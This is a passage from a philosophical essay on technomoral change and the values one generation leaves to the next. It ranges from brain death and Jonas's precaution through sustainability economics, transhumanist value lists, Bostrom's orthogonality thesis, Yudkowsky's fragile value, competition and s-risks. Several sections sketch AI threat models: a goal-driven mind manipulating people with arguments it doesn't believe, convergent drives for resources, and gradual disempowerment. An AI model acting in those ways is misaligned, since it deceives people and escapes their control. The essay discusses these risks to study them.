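In the comparison of Northland and Southland, aims stayed fixed while power grew. New machines can also change people's aims, which the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and others call technomoral change. Once people can do something, others may start to blame them for not doing it. Miller gives the example of sprint judges, who decided races by eye in the early years of the modern Olympics but had to use photo-finish cameras soon after they became available.

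The mechanical ventilator had a much larger effect. Before hospitals had ventilators, a patient whose brain had stopped working also stopped breathing, and the heart failed within minutes, so doctors seldom had to ask which of these events was death. By the 1960s intensive care wards held patients whose hearts were beating although their brains would never work again. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should declare such patients dead and then switch off the ventilator. Its reasons were that these patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old criteria of death could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs to transplant. Most rich countries have since adopted some version of the proposal. Switching off the ventilator while the patient was still warm and breathing, which might once have looked like killing, became normal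 medical practice once doctors had declared the patient dead.

Perhaps nobody's deepest values changed. People had always thought it wrong to kill patients and good to save them, and they needed a new rule because a machine had separated signs of death that used to occur together. Haldane's example of hygiene worked the same way. A less comfortable possibility is that the demand for organs helped to change where people drew the line between life and death. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas suspected this almost at once. He argued that nobody knows exactly where life ends, and that when in doubt doctors should treat the patient as alive.

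Either way, the case weakens a common defence of expansion, that later generations approve of what they have inherited. Most people today are glad to have transplants, and they may well be right, but the machines helped to produce the moral view people now use to judge them. Southlanders whose families have eaten cheap meat for three generations will probably approve of the sheds too, so their approval is weak evidence that the sheds were a good idea.

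### Jonas on power that outruns foresight

Jonas extended his caution about dying patients to the whole of technology in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He observed that older moral rules mostly concerned people who lived at the same time and fairly near one another. Someone could keep a promise or help a neighbour without knowing anything about the climate two centuries later. Nature seemed able to look after itself, and no action could threaten the existence of mankind. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate over generations and may be irreversible. People's ability to predict these effects also lags behind their ability to cause them. Jonas inferred that people now have a duty to find out how their actions may affect the distant future, and to allow for how little they can know about it.

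Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of one's actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Immanuel Kant had asked whether a person could consistently will that everybody act on the same principle. Jonas argued that this test would not protect the future, because a generation could consistently will to live splendidly and be the last. He held that people may risk their own lives but not the life of mankind.

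This requires a reason why there should be human beings at all. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) presents Jonas's principle as prior to Kant's, since Kant took it for granted that people exist. It adds that valuing extinction is absurd because it means valuing the end of all valuing. But this is not absurd, because a pessimist can prefer a future in which nobody prefers anything, just as a man who writes a will cares about a time when he will not care about anything.

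Jonas reasoned instead that living things have purposes, that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that it reaches its highest form in beings who can take responsibility. His clearest example of a duty anyone can see was the newborn child, whose mere breathing obliges the adults around it to care for it. The example is powerful, but it shows what people owe to a child who already exists, not that they must have more children. And, as an anti-realist would point out, the fact that creatures pursue things does not show that their pursuing them is good.

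Jonas held that people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He argued that evolution proceeds in small steps, many of which can fail without disaster, while technology takes large steps and may leave no time to correct a mistake. He added that there are far more ways to spoil a complicated thing than to improve it, and that people who gamble with the future are risking what belongs to others. He would let a statesman risk everything to avert the worst evil, such as the destruction of his people, but not to make a tolerable life better.

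Suppose a project has a 99% chance of doubling everyone's income and a 1% chance of ending human life. Under Jonas's rule, we can reject it without working out whether the income is worth the risk, which seems right. But read literally, the rule also forbids the project if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion. That looks far too strict, because almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster.

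Inaction can also lead to catastrophe. Research on viruses might start a pandemic, and a ban on the research might leave people defenceless against one. Cass Sunstein made this objection to precautionary principles in general in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he argued that they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Jonas allows gambling to prevent a great evil, which helps a little, because it lets people do the research if a natural pandemic is the greater threat. But they need probabilities to know which threat is greater, and Jonas's rule was attractive partly because it seemed to work without them.

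The word "genuine" is another difficulty. Jonas meant a life with freedom and responsibility, so a contented population under chemical control would not count. A Southlander could use the same word to defend the servant caste as the only truly human way to live. The politics are also awkward, because Jonas doubted that voters would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary and considered whether a well-meaning, well-informed tyranny might do better. Russell's reply to scientific reformers applies here, since average officials would run such a tyranny.

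Even if Jonas is right, he rules out only the expansions of power that endanger humanity or what makes it human. Most new technology endangers neither. His principle also places few limits on how much people or animals may suffer, as long as genuine human life goes on.

### Leaving people the means

A defender of neutral expansion can argue from the same ignorance about the future that worried Jonas. People who know little about what their descendants will want have reason to leave them things that are useful for almost any purpose, just as someone packing for a stranger's journey would do better to pack money than skis.

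In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls listed what he called primary goods, which a rational person wants whatever else he wants. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. A nun and a racing driver disagree about how to live, but each can use freedom of movement and some money. If later generations get more of all these goods, they can apparently pursue their own aims better, and nobody alive now has to guess what those aims will be. This is the most persuasive case for expanding technological power without regard to values, because doing so respects people who do not yet exist and cannot be consulted.

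Rawls used primary goods to judge how fairly institutions divide things among citizens, and he did not conclude that growth should go on forever. He required each generation to save enough to help establish and maintain just institutions, after which the required further saving could fall to zero. He thought great wealth was unnecessary for a good society and, past some point, likely to be a distraction. The neutrality he defended also has moral limits, since his principles of justice would forbid the Southlanders from spending their growing income on keeping a caste in service.

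Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods, such as money and personal liberty, do not serve all ways of life equally well. They are all-purpose only in the sense that almost everyone can use them for something. They are very useful to someone with an individual project, but less useful to someone who wants to live in a village where everyone shares a faith and works the same land, because that life depends on what the neighbours want. More income may even make that life harder, because young people can then afford to leave for the city.

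In a 1991 lecture, *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*, Robert Solow applied a similar idea to natural resources. He said that the present generation must leave its successors the capacity to be as well off as it is, but does not owe them any particular thing. If people use up a copper mine but leave behind enough machinery and knowledge to replace what the copper did, they have met the obligation. Solow thought the obligation had to be this general because nobody can predict the tastes and technology of later people, and a duty to leave everything untouched would prevent almost any human activity. In a later lecture for Resources for the Future, *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, he described sustainability as an injunction to preserve productive capacity for the indefinite future.

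John Hartwick had worked out in 1977 how this could be possible with a resource that runs out. Suppose yearly output Q depends on machines K and oil use R:

Q = Kᵃ × Rᵇ

In the model, population stays constant, machines do not wear out, and oil earns its owners a share b of output. Hartwick's rule is to invest that share in machines and consume the rest.

Output then grows at a times the growth rate of machines plus b times the growth rate of oil use. Machines grow at the rate bQ/K. Owners will leave oil in the ground only if its price rises as fast as the return on machines, which is aQ/K. Since the price of oil is bQ/R, oil use must grow at the growth rate of output minus aQ/K. Writing g for the growth rate of output gives:

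g = a(bQ/K) + b(g − aQ/K) = bg

Since b is less than 1, g must be zero. If a is larger than b, the oil never quite runs out, and output and consumption stay constant forever while oil use keeps shrinking. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, for example, people can halve their oil use and keep output steady with about 26% more machines.

The mathematics is sound, but the controversial assumption is in the first equation, which implies that enough machinery can always make up for less oil, however little remains. That may be roughly right for fuel, since solar panels can also power a pump. The assumption is much less plausible for a stable climate, and it hardly makes sense for a species of whale.

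Beckerman (1994), in *‘Sustainable Development’*, attacks both sides of this dispute. He argues that strong sustainability, which puts protecting nature above every other consideration, is morally unacceptable, and that weak sustainability, which lets people compensate for the resources they use, adds nothing to the ordinary economic aim of maximising welfare. He also thinks it is irrational to demand that well-being never decline. If well-being in three successive generations is 100, 300 and 290, the last step is a decline, yet both later generations are far better off than they would be at a steady 100. This objection doesn't apply to Solow's obligation, which sets a floor at the level of the present generation. That floor also adds a constraint to welfare maximisation, which might otherwise impoverish one generation to enrich another.

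### Leaving particular things

The UN commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland had given the best-known definition of sustainable development in *Our Common Future* (1987). It said development should meet present needs without undermining the ability of later generations to meet theirs. This resembles Solow's position, except that needs are more specific than well-being. A larger television, for example, doesn't meet a person's need for clean water. The commission gave priority to the needs of the world's poor and called for more growth to meet them. It also called for conserving plant and animal species, partly because extinction limits what later generations can do.

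In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, published in a 1999 collection on fairness and the future, Brian Barry said that sustainability means maintaining the value of some X into the future, and that the dispute is over what X should be. If X is the satisfaction of desires, people could meet the obligation by changing the desires. Barry imagined later people strolling contentedly on artificial turf, among plastic trees and electronic birds. He thought something terrible would have happened to them if they did not miss real grass, trees and birds.

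Barry's own X is the opportunity to live a good life according to one's own conception of what a good life is. Successors should be able to live well by present standards, but they should have other options too. This is a more demanding form of neutrality than Solow's. A rich society with one permitted way of life could have enormous productive capacity and still fail Barry's test. (Value lock-in would be an extreme failure of this sort, and MacAskill's idea of viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future whatever that turns out to be, shares Barry's wish to leave the answer open.)

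The plastic trees are a problem for Barry, though, because the people living among them are following their own conception of a good life. His objection therefore has to rest partly on present ideas of what is worth wanting. He can correctly say that these people have lost the opportunity to choose real trees, but every generation loses some opportunities, such as working as a royal falconer, and nobody thinks they must all be kept open. Somebody has to judge which ones are worth the sacrifices needed to keep them open. It is also unclear how far Barry's principle applies to conceptions of the good life that require servants or cheap meat.

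G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defended particular things more directly in *Rescuing Conservatism*, which appeared in 2011, after his death. He thought people have reason to keep valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. In his view, a museum should not destroy a good painting to obtain a slightly better one. Cohen valued the painting itself, whereas a maximiser cares only about the amount of value it contains and would count the replacement as an improvement. He accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to keep it.

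Cohen's view suggests that Jamieson's replacement case is so disturbing because it treats people as containers for happiness. Someone who values the existing people will object even if their replacements would be happier in total, though she will probably add that people, unlike paintings, have rights.

An example shows the difference between these views. Suppose a country has productive capital worth 1,000 units, and its people can continue to live as well as they do now if they keep at least that much. The total includes 40 units for the timber in a valley of thousand-year-old trees. An electricity company could flood the valley and build a power station worth 140 units after costs. It could instead put smaller dams on a river that industry has already spoiled, for a net gain of 70.

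| | Productive capital | Old forest |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 1,000 | stands |
| Dam the spoiled river | 1,070 | stands |
| Flood the valley | 1,100 | gone |

The obligation Solow described permits all three options. He also allowed that people may protect a particular landscape for its own sake, but they would need a reason beyond sustainability. Someone who wanted only to maximize capacity would flood the valley.

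To count the forest itself, an economist must ask whether it is worth more than the extra 30 units. If each of ten generations would give 5 units to have it, the total is 50, and the forest should stand. But if the economist gives each generation half the weight of the one before, the total never reaches 10, and the valley should be flooded. And if people who grow up without old forests would pay nothing for one, destroying the forest also removes the evidence that it was worth keeping.

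Barry's principle favours leaving the valley unflooded, at least if some later people might build their idea of a good life around wild places. Keeping the forest also leaves the choice open. Heirs with 1,070 units and a forest can still flood the valley if they want the electricity more, but heirs with 1,100 units and a reservoir cannot get back a thousand-year-old forest, even though their general capacity is higher.

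Cohen would count losing the trees as a loss even if no later person missed them. He would probably think keeping them was worth 30 units. But a country with twenty such valleys would give up 600 units to save them all, and if those units would otherwise fund clinics in poor districts, that begins to look like too much. Cohen doesn't say how to weigh a forest against a clinic, and perhaps there is no general way to do it. He does exclude injustice from the things worth conserving, so the age of Southland's caste system is no reason to keep it. Anyone who applies his principle must therefore already be able to tell a valuable inheritance from a cruel one.

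## Whether good values follow from greater intelligence, 1990–2014

People today may be bad at telling which inherited values are worth keeping and which are cruel, but greater intelligence might make their descendants better at it. Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, held a strong version of this hope.

The philosopher Max More drew up the first Extropian Principles in 1990. He meant "extropy" as a metaphor for the opposite of entropy, and More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defines it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. His first principle was boundless expansion. In the wording of August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reprinted, this meant seeking more intelligence, wisdom and "personal power", an unlimited lifespan and expansion into the universe. By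 1996 he also expected longer lives to make people wiser and less reckless. (Effective accelerationists, who appeared in 2022, treat growth as a goal in itself.)

More kept revising the principle. By 1996 he had replaced "personal power" with "effectiveness". He later renamed the principle perpetual progress because, as he recalls in *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, some people thought "boundless expansion" sounded like a wish to pave over everything in the universe. In the 2003 version, which appears in The Rational Argumentator as *Principles of Extropy*, he wrote of growing "in healthy directions". This was a significant concession, because someone now has to decide which directions are healthy.

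The Extropians opposed coercion and wanted people to tolerate one another, and these values limited what people could do with their power. Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, recalled that an early list had included "cooperative diversity". The Extropians would have freed Southland's servant caste. But the sheds break none of their principles, because a free market can supply cheap meat to willing buyers. Their trust in markets also drew criticism from people who shared their enthusiasm for technology. *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* argues that technical advances are true progress only if people also come to share the costs, risks and benefits more justly.

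### Joy, growth and choice

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted values that could apply to minds very different from ours. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) begins with happiness, but points out that the happiest possible universe might be a single unending wave of bliss, with no thought or life in it. He therefore adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But a powerful mind that cared only about happiness and growth could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones, as in Jamieson's replacement case. Goertzel adds choice to discourage this, so his three values are joy, growth and choice.

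These values count against static bliss, painless replacement and a world where nobody decides anything. Goertzel also discusses a more abstract proposal by Rafal Smigrodzki, which amounts to "create goals, and rules that will achieve those goals". This principle is too abstract to exclude anything, since, as Goertzel points out, even a psychopath's programme could satisfy it if it were consistent.

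Goertzel admits that people cannot maximise all three of his values at once and must weight them, but he gives no weights, so two of his followers could favour very different futures. Suppose one future scores 100 for joy and 10 for growth, while another scores 20 for joy and 100 for growth. With equal weights, the second future wins by 60 to 55. If joy counts for 70% and growth for 30%, the first wins by 73 to 44.

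Choice also protects people least where they would need it most. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel sides with the one whose choice leads to more joy and growth overall. A superintelligent mind that wants the matter in someone's body could often claim that its choice does so. He considers putting choice first, but worries that everyone might then withdraw into private video games and stay miserable for eternity. He gives even less protection to what already exists. In a universe with no room left, he would choose growth over preservation, which Cohen would object to.

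Goertzel leaves compassion off the list because he thinks it follows from the other three values. Kindness to others usually gets them to contribute to joy and growth, and he thinks it evolved in small tribes whose members kept one another alive. This explains kindness towards useful allies, but it gives no reason to be kind to a hen, which lays the same number of eggs whether or not people are kind to it. Goertzel claims only that a moderate amount of compassion tends to arise.

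Goertzel doesn't think reason can prove such principles. He suggests that some persuade us because they are "universal attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many complex systems. But a pattern can arise often without being good, as parasitism has in evolution. His later essay *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (2011) describes growth as possibilities becoming actual, as when a seed becomes a plant, and choice as narrowing what might happen. A growing tumour also makes possibilities actual. Of the three principles, only joy distinguishes the tumour from the seed in a way a patient would recognise, and Goertzel writes that joy "just is".

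### Whether cleverer successors would act better

A moral realist can offer something firmer than attractors. Her optimistic argument has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Better reasoners discover more of these truths, as they discover more mathematics.
3. Someone who recognises a moral truth is moved to act on it.

If all three premises are true, and the motive in the third is strong enough, much more intelligent successors should act much better than we do. Peter Singer offered some support for the second premise in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he compared reasoning to an escalator. People begin by justifying themselves to their own group, and the need to be consistent can lead them to conclude that a stranger's interests count as much as their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, believed roughly this whole argument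 in the late 1990s.

The evidence from humans is mixed. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, however, reported in 2019 that groups with higher intelligence scores cooperated more in games that players repeated many times. But cooperation was profitable in the long run in those games, so the more intelligent players may simply have been better at seeing what was in their own interest.

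In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the view that good values follow from greater intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that, with some exceptions, a mind could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a mind whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach would learn physics if that improved the count. It might also learn moral philosophy to predict which arguments would persuade people to leave the beach alone, without caring whether those arguments were sound.

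Bostrom can hold the thesis without denying moral realism, because he can attack the third premise alone. He takes one reply from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone without a desire. He also replies that even if moral beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire could overwhelm them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that his replies to critics rely on the possibility of final goals that are both stable and overwhelming. Addiction makes such goals easier to imagine, though many addicts hate their craving and some overcome it.

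*Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version in three steps. Superintelligent agents with almost arbitrary goals are possible in principle. If people can build artificial minds of human ability, they can give those minds a very wide range of goals. The same is true of any superintelligent mind people could build, directly or through other machines. This version avoids claiming that every mind can have every goal, since a superintelligent mind whose goal was to be stupid would not remain superintelligent for long.

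A moral realist can reply that some moral truths motivate by themselves. Bostrom thinks possible minds would fill nearly all of a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of that graph, since any mind intelligent enough to discover them would begin to pursue them. A seemingly intelligent mind whose final goal is to count grains of sand would then have to be either less intelligent than it seems or in the process of changing its goal.

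This reply works only if the motive to do what one believes is right always outweighs other motives. Many people believe they should give more to charity and feel some desire to do so, but spend the money on a new sofa instead. A realist can say that a fully rational mind would never do this. But she then means more by "rational" than skill at finding means to ends, and Bostrom can accept her definition because his claim is about that skill. A sand-counting AI that is irrational in her sense might still outwit everyone who wanted to keep the beach.

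Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, so an optimist can accept it and still expect most minds people actually produce to be decent. That expectation is fairly reasonable for grandchildren, who inherit human feelings and grow up among people who love them, but much less so for a mind built from scratch.

In the same paper, Bostrom argues that minds with very different final goals would tend to want some of the same things, such as survival and resources. These resemble Rawls's primary goods, which defenders of neutral expansion want to leave to later people. If Bostrom is right, those defenders should find out what the recipients want before leaving them such goods.

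### Fragile values

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that successors who inherited most human values might still create a terrible future, because losing one component could destroy nearly all the value of the rest. He compared this to dialling a telephone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the caller's friend. In one of his examples, minds that kept almost every human value but lost boredom would find the single best experience and repeat it forever. In another, minds that lost only the value of conscious experience might fill the universe with intelligent activity that nobody felt.

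A mind that values happiness, knowledge and variety equally would divide 90 units of effort into 30 for each. If its makers forgot to include variety, it would spend 45 units each on happiness and knowledge and none on variety, because any effort spent on variety would leave less for the two goods it values.

Whether that is a disaster depends on how the goods combine. If we add them, both futures are worth 90 and nothing is lost. If we multiply them, the first is worth 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 and the second is worth 45 × 45 × 0 = 0. Yudkowsky's claim is much closer to multiplying. A strict hedonist would consider neither future ideal, and would see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever if it never became less pleasant. So people who call value fragile are partly describing their own values, though most people would probably share their dismay at the endless repetition.

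The fragility of value makes it risky to let a written list of values govern the future. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky had already proposed preserving a procedure instead. In his opening example, Fred must choose between two boxes and asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, Fred's deeper wish is for box B. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to work out what all people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act where these improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. He wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

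Goertzel had objected to an earlier form of this idea, in which Yudkowsky spoke of preserving what is "humane", meaning what people wish they were. Most people consider belief in God a good part of human nature, so an AI with humane values would apparently have to share a belief that Goertzel thinks does great harm. Extrapolation partly resolves this objection. If there is no God, people who knew more would stop believing in one, just as Fred would stop asking for box A.

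His other objection is harder to answer. Working out what people would want if they were wiser requires a standard of wisdom, and different ways of combining people's wishes might give different results. The result also depends on whose wishes are included. Yudkowsky's procedure extrapolates the wishes of human beings, so the hens in Southland's sheds count only if people would come to care about them. Northlanders might, after learning what the hens feel. If Southlanders learned the same facts and still wanted cheap meat, the wishes would conflict, the AI would do nothing and the sheds would stay open.

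### What competition selects

A society with excellent values and a good procedure for revising them could still lose to a more ruthless neighbour. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that unguided evolution may remove much of what makes life worth living. The pleasures people take in music, jokes, friendship and philosophy may survive partly because they have helped people win mates and allies. These pleasures might disappear if more efficient workers could do without them. He also imagined minds copied from brains into computers that handed one task after another to specialised software, until the economy was flourishing but nobody in it was conscious.

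Suppose 99% of a population spends a little on such pleasures and grows by 9% in each round, while the other 1% spends everything on growth and grows by 10%. After 500 rounds the two groups are about equal in size. After 1,000 rounds the second group outnumbers the first by about 93 to 1.

But the pleasure-loving group has also been growing. It is in danger only when room runs out or its larger neighbour attacks. Carl Shulman in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2013 offered a further reason for hope. People who want a happy distant future can put off their pleasures, grow by 10% like everyone else, and spend what they have gained once the competition is over. This seems right for anyone who cares only about the final total, but it requires that the competition eventually end and that people who have postponed music for 1,000 rounds still want it.

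Some values can't be postponed. A group that wants to preserve an old forest can't clear it now and act on that value later. Relieving pain is similar, because a hen that suffers during the competition will not benefit from a kinder policy afterwards.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) suggests that competition has shaped history more than deliberate attempts to follow values. Its best example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The country largely gave up firearms, and a samurai-dominated social order lasted for over 200 years. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan took up guns again and adopted many Western institutions to avoid colonisation, although its ruling elite had wanted neither.

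Japan never disarmed as completely as the story suggests, because many villagers kept guns to frighten boar and deer away from their crops. The values of the Tokugawa order also resisted competition for more than two centuries, while the shoguns controlled their rivals at home and foreign powers mostly stayed away. The order ended when one of those conditions failed. Some of what Japan lost was not worth keeping, such as the samurai's hereditary privileges over farmers and merchants, which foreign pressure helped to end. Competition can remove a caste system that weakens an army, just as it can remove a musical tradition.

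Clarke and Whittlestone also cite farming peoples, who gradually killed off hunter-gatherers, and states that fell behind because they were slow to industrialise. These cases support Ellul's view that rivals can make a technology very hard to refuse. They are weaker evidence about happiness, because living people need a minimum of well-being to go on working and fighting, which has limited how far competition could reduce it. Clarke and Whittlestone worry that this limit might not apply to digital people, who could edit their own preferences to become more productive.

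*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a similar worry about ordinary people. It argues that markets and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all this work, a state could neglect its citizens without becoming weaker. Joe Carlsmith took up the general question in a talk that year, *Can Goodness Compete?*, using locusts to represent creatures that want only to consume as much as they can. Good people could perhaps keep up with the locusts by postponing everything else, but not while leaving weaker neighbours in peace, because the locusts would eat those neighbours and use what they gained.

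Bostrom's remedy in 2004 was coordination under a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which might be a democratic government. It could tax or forbid the most ruthless ways of getting ahead. It would also be more able than anyone in history to impose a mistake on everyone permanently, which was close to Lewis's fear about the Conditioners. Choosing between the two dangers requires guessing how bad unrestrained competition would be and how wisely a world government would use its power. Tokugawa Japan is about the best evidence available for either guess.

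### Values that follow machines

The Irish philosopher John Danaher thinks people who worry about the future imagine great changes in technology but surprisingly small changes in values. In *Axiological Futurism*, he proposes studying future values systematically. In his account, a society's values can change in three ways. People can add or remove things they consider good, widen or narrow the circle of beings whose interests count, or rank goods and beings differently. New ideas can cause these changes, and so can new machines, as the ventilator may have.

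Danaher takes an example from the historian Ian Morris, who argues that a society's values follow from how it captures energy. Foragers depend on one another's luck in finding food, so they share and are fairly equal. Farming societies without machines needed heavy manual labour, often from slaves, and their members came to regard inequality as right. Societies that burn fossil fuels need mobile and specialised workers, and their members tend to favour political and gender equality. If Morris is right, clever people in each kind of society may have used much of their intelligence to justify whatever arrangements their economy needed.

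Danaher suggests it was probably no accident that states abolished slavery after industrialisation began. But machines can also help slavery expand. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made American cotton far more profitable, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s while its mills kept buying slave-grown American cotton. Material conditions mattered, but Britain's abolitionists also had to argue and organise.

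In his own model, which he calls informed speculation, Danaher replaces energy with intelligence. He draws a triangle whose corners stand for societies that rely on individual, collective or artificial intelligence, and places real societies somewhere inside it. Each form of intelligence goes with values that protect and encourage it. A society that relied on individual problem-solvers, for example, would treat them as the most important moral subjects and reward them for their intelligence. On this model, greater intelligence moves people's values towards whatever supports their society's way of solving problems, which may have little to do with moral truth.

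Danaher also hopes that a wider study will show whether valuable futures are as rare and fragile as Yudkowsky and others suppose. Most of us would find a medieval monk's ideal society oppressive, and he would be horrified by ours, yet few people think the present is worthless. This is some evidence against extreme fragility, but it is weak because medieval and modern people all feel pain, get bored and love their friends, while the minds that worry Yudkowsky might do none of these.

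### Making people better on purpose

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu didn't want to wait for machines or competition to change people's values. In a 2008 paper and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argued that harming is easier than helping. A driver can kill a dozen people by steering into a crowd, but most drivers will never get the chance to save a dozen lives. Like Jonas, they thought there are more ways to damage something that works well than to improve it. They argued that cognitive enhancement, such as drugs or genetic changes that improve memory and reasoning, would be dangerous on its own because it would let more people make weapons that could kill millions.

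The danger from such a weapon grows as more people learn to make it, even if no one's values get worse. Suppose one person in a million would use it if she could make it. If 1,000 people have the skill, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1%. If a million people have the skill, the chance is about 63%.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that people urgently need moral enhancement, by which they meant strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They thought humans had evolved to care about small groups and the near future, and that education had not done enough to correct this. They also thought there would be strong reasons to make a drug or genetic treatment for this compulsory if scientists found one that was safe and effective.

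In the calculation, halving the share of potential killers would lower the chance of an attack from 63% to about 39%. The treatment would have to reduce that share a thousandfold to bring the chance back to 0.1%. As Russell saw with his benevolence injections, the treatment would have to work on the people who would least want it. A compulsory programme might reach them, but a government would then decide which dispositions are moral, and Southland's government could easily choose obedience.

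In a well-known 2005 experiment, volunteers who inhaled the hormone oxytocin trusted strangers with more money, but later researchers mostly failed to repeat the result. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin can make people favour their own group, nearly the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu wanted.

John Harris, a philosopher at Manchester who favours cognitive enhancement, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to stand but free to fall, and argued that a treatment that made it impossible to do wrong would take away the freedom that gives doing right its value. Persson and Savulescu answered that a treatment could make people more like those who are already kind, and that nobody thinks kind people lack free will. This seems a good answer for any treatment that only changes how strongly people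 feel. Harris's objection is stronger against a treatment that blocks certain choices, although even then the victim of a planned massacre might reasonably value her life above the killer's freedom to kill her.

Harris's other argument supports the hope that intelligence improves values. He thought prejudices such as racism rest largely on false beliefs, so education and clearer reasoning will do more against them than a drug that alters feelings. Better reasoning also helps kind people choose help that works. He is probably right about many prejudices, and cognitive enhancement could be a partial moral enhancement in those cases. It wouldn't change a Southlander who already knows how much the hens suffer and doesn't care. Persson and Savulescu recognised that her indifference is a separate problem, but they had no treatment that would reliably make her care.

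## Suffering as the value to carry forward, 2011–2026

Many real people resemble the Southlander who knows what the hens feel and doesn't care. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, the American writer Brian Tomasik (2011) points to brilliant people who understand how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway. Like Bostrom, he thinks far more intelligent beings could be just as indifferent, and that competition may keep human values from controlling the future. More surprisingly, he claims that greater power would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in charge and kept values we would recognise.

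Tomasik describes four ways this could happen if people or their descendants settled space. They might spread wild animals by making other planets habitable or by sending out capsules of living things, and he thinks most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. They might run computer simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings, for example to study evolution or rehearse a war. They might use enormous numbers of what he calls suffering subroutines, small programs that learn from something like pain, and keep using them because they were profitable. Or the worst suffering might come from a discovery nobody has yet imagined.

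The British philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that nobody has found any such animals, that environmentalists would want to leave them alone, and that it is easier to send a capsule that seeds life than a probe that rescues animals.

He also argues from energy. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's light, and a civilisation that captured most of that light could run vastly more minds than biology ever has. Suppose it rescued every suffering animal within reach and then created a million new minds for each one. If one in a thousand of the new minds suffered as the animals had, there would be a thousand times as much suffering.

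Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. This is a personal guess, and it ignores happiness, so someone who also values happiness can't tell from it whether the future would be good. Some of his mechanisms are weak. He concedes that making planets habitable would take thousands of years and may not matter once digital minds exist, and nobody knows how to test whether a program feels anything when it gets a low score. The energy argument requires only that a small fraction of a very large population be miserable, and every large society so far has had such a fraction.

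### Risks of astronomical suffering

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived in hellish conditions, that would be 10¹⁶ suffering minds, more than 80,000 times the number of humans ever born.

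Many people think some fates are worse than death, and Sotala and Gloor extend this judgement to whole civilisations. In a 2016 study they cite, most of the severely ill hospital patients who took part considered being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. Such predictions may be unreliable because people often adapt to conditions they dreaded, but some people do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

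Sotala and Gloor define an astronomical suffering outcome as one in which part of a huge population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history combined, even if most people are happy. In their net suffering outcome, people with mostly miserable lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the miserable outnumber the happy among all the people who will ever live.

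Suppose one generation contains 4 billion happy people and 6 billion miserable ones, and the next and last generation contains 20 billion happy people and 1 billion miserable ones. The earlier generation has a net suffering outcome, but there is no pan-generational one, because the happy outnumber the miserable by 24 billion to 7 billion overall. A classical utilitarian might accept the earlier generation's misery if it were the only way to reach the later one, but would always want to avoid a future in which the total across all generations was negative.

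Sotala and Gloor argue that almost every plausible value system gives some reason to prevent s-risks. Someone who believes in rights, for example, would object to creating minds that suffer enormously and cannot escape. Preventing s-risks is therefore a good candidate for a value that people who disagree about much else could preserve together. The agreement ends when a measure makes s-risks less likely but extinction more likely. Sotala and Gloor sensibly recommend looking for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other, but people will still disagree where none exists.

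### What happened to farmed animals

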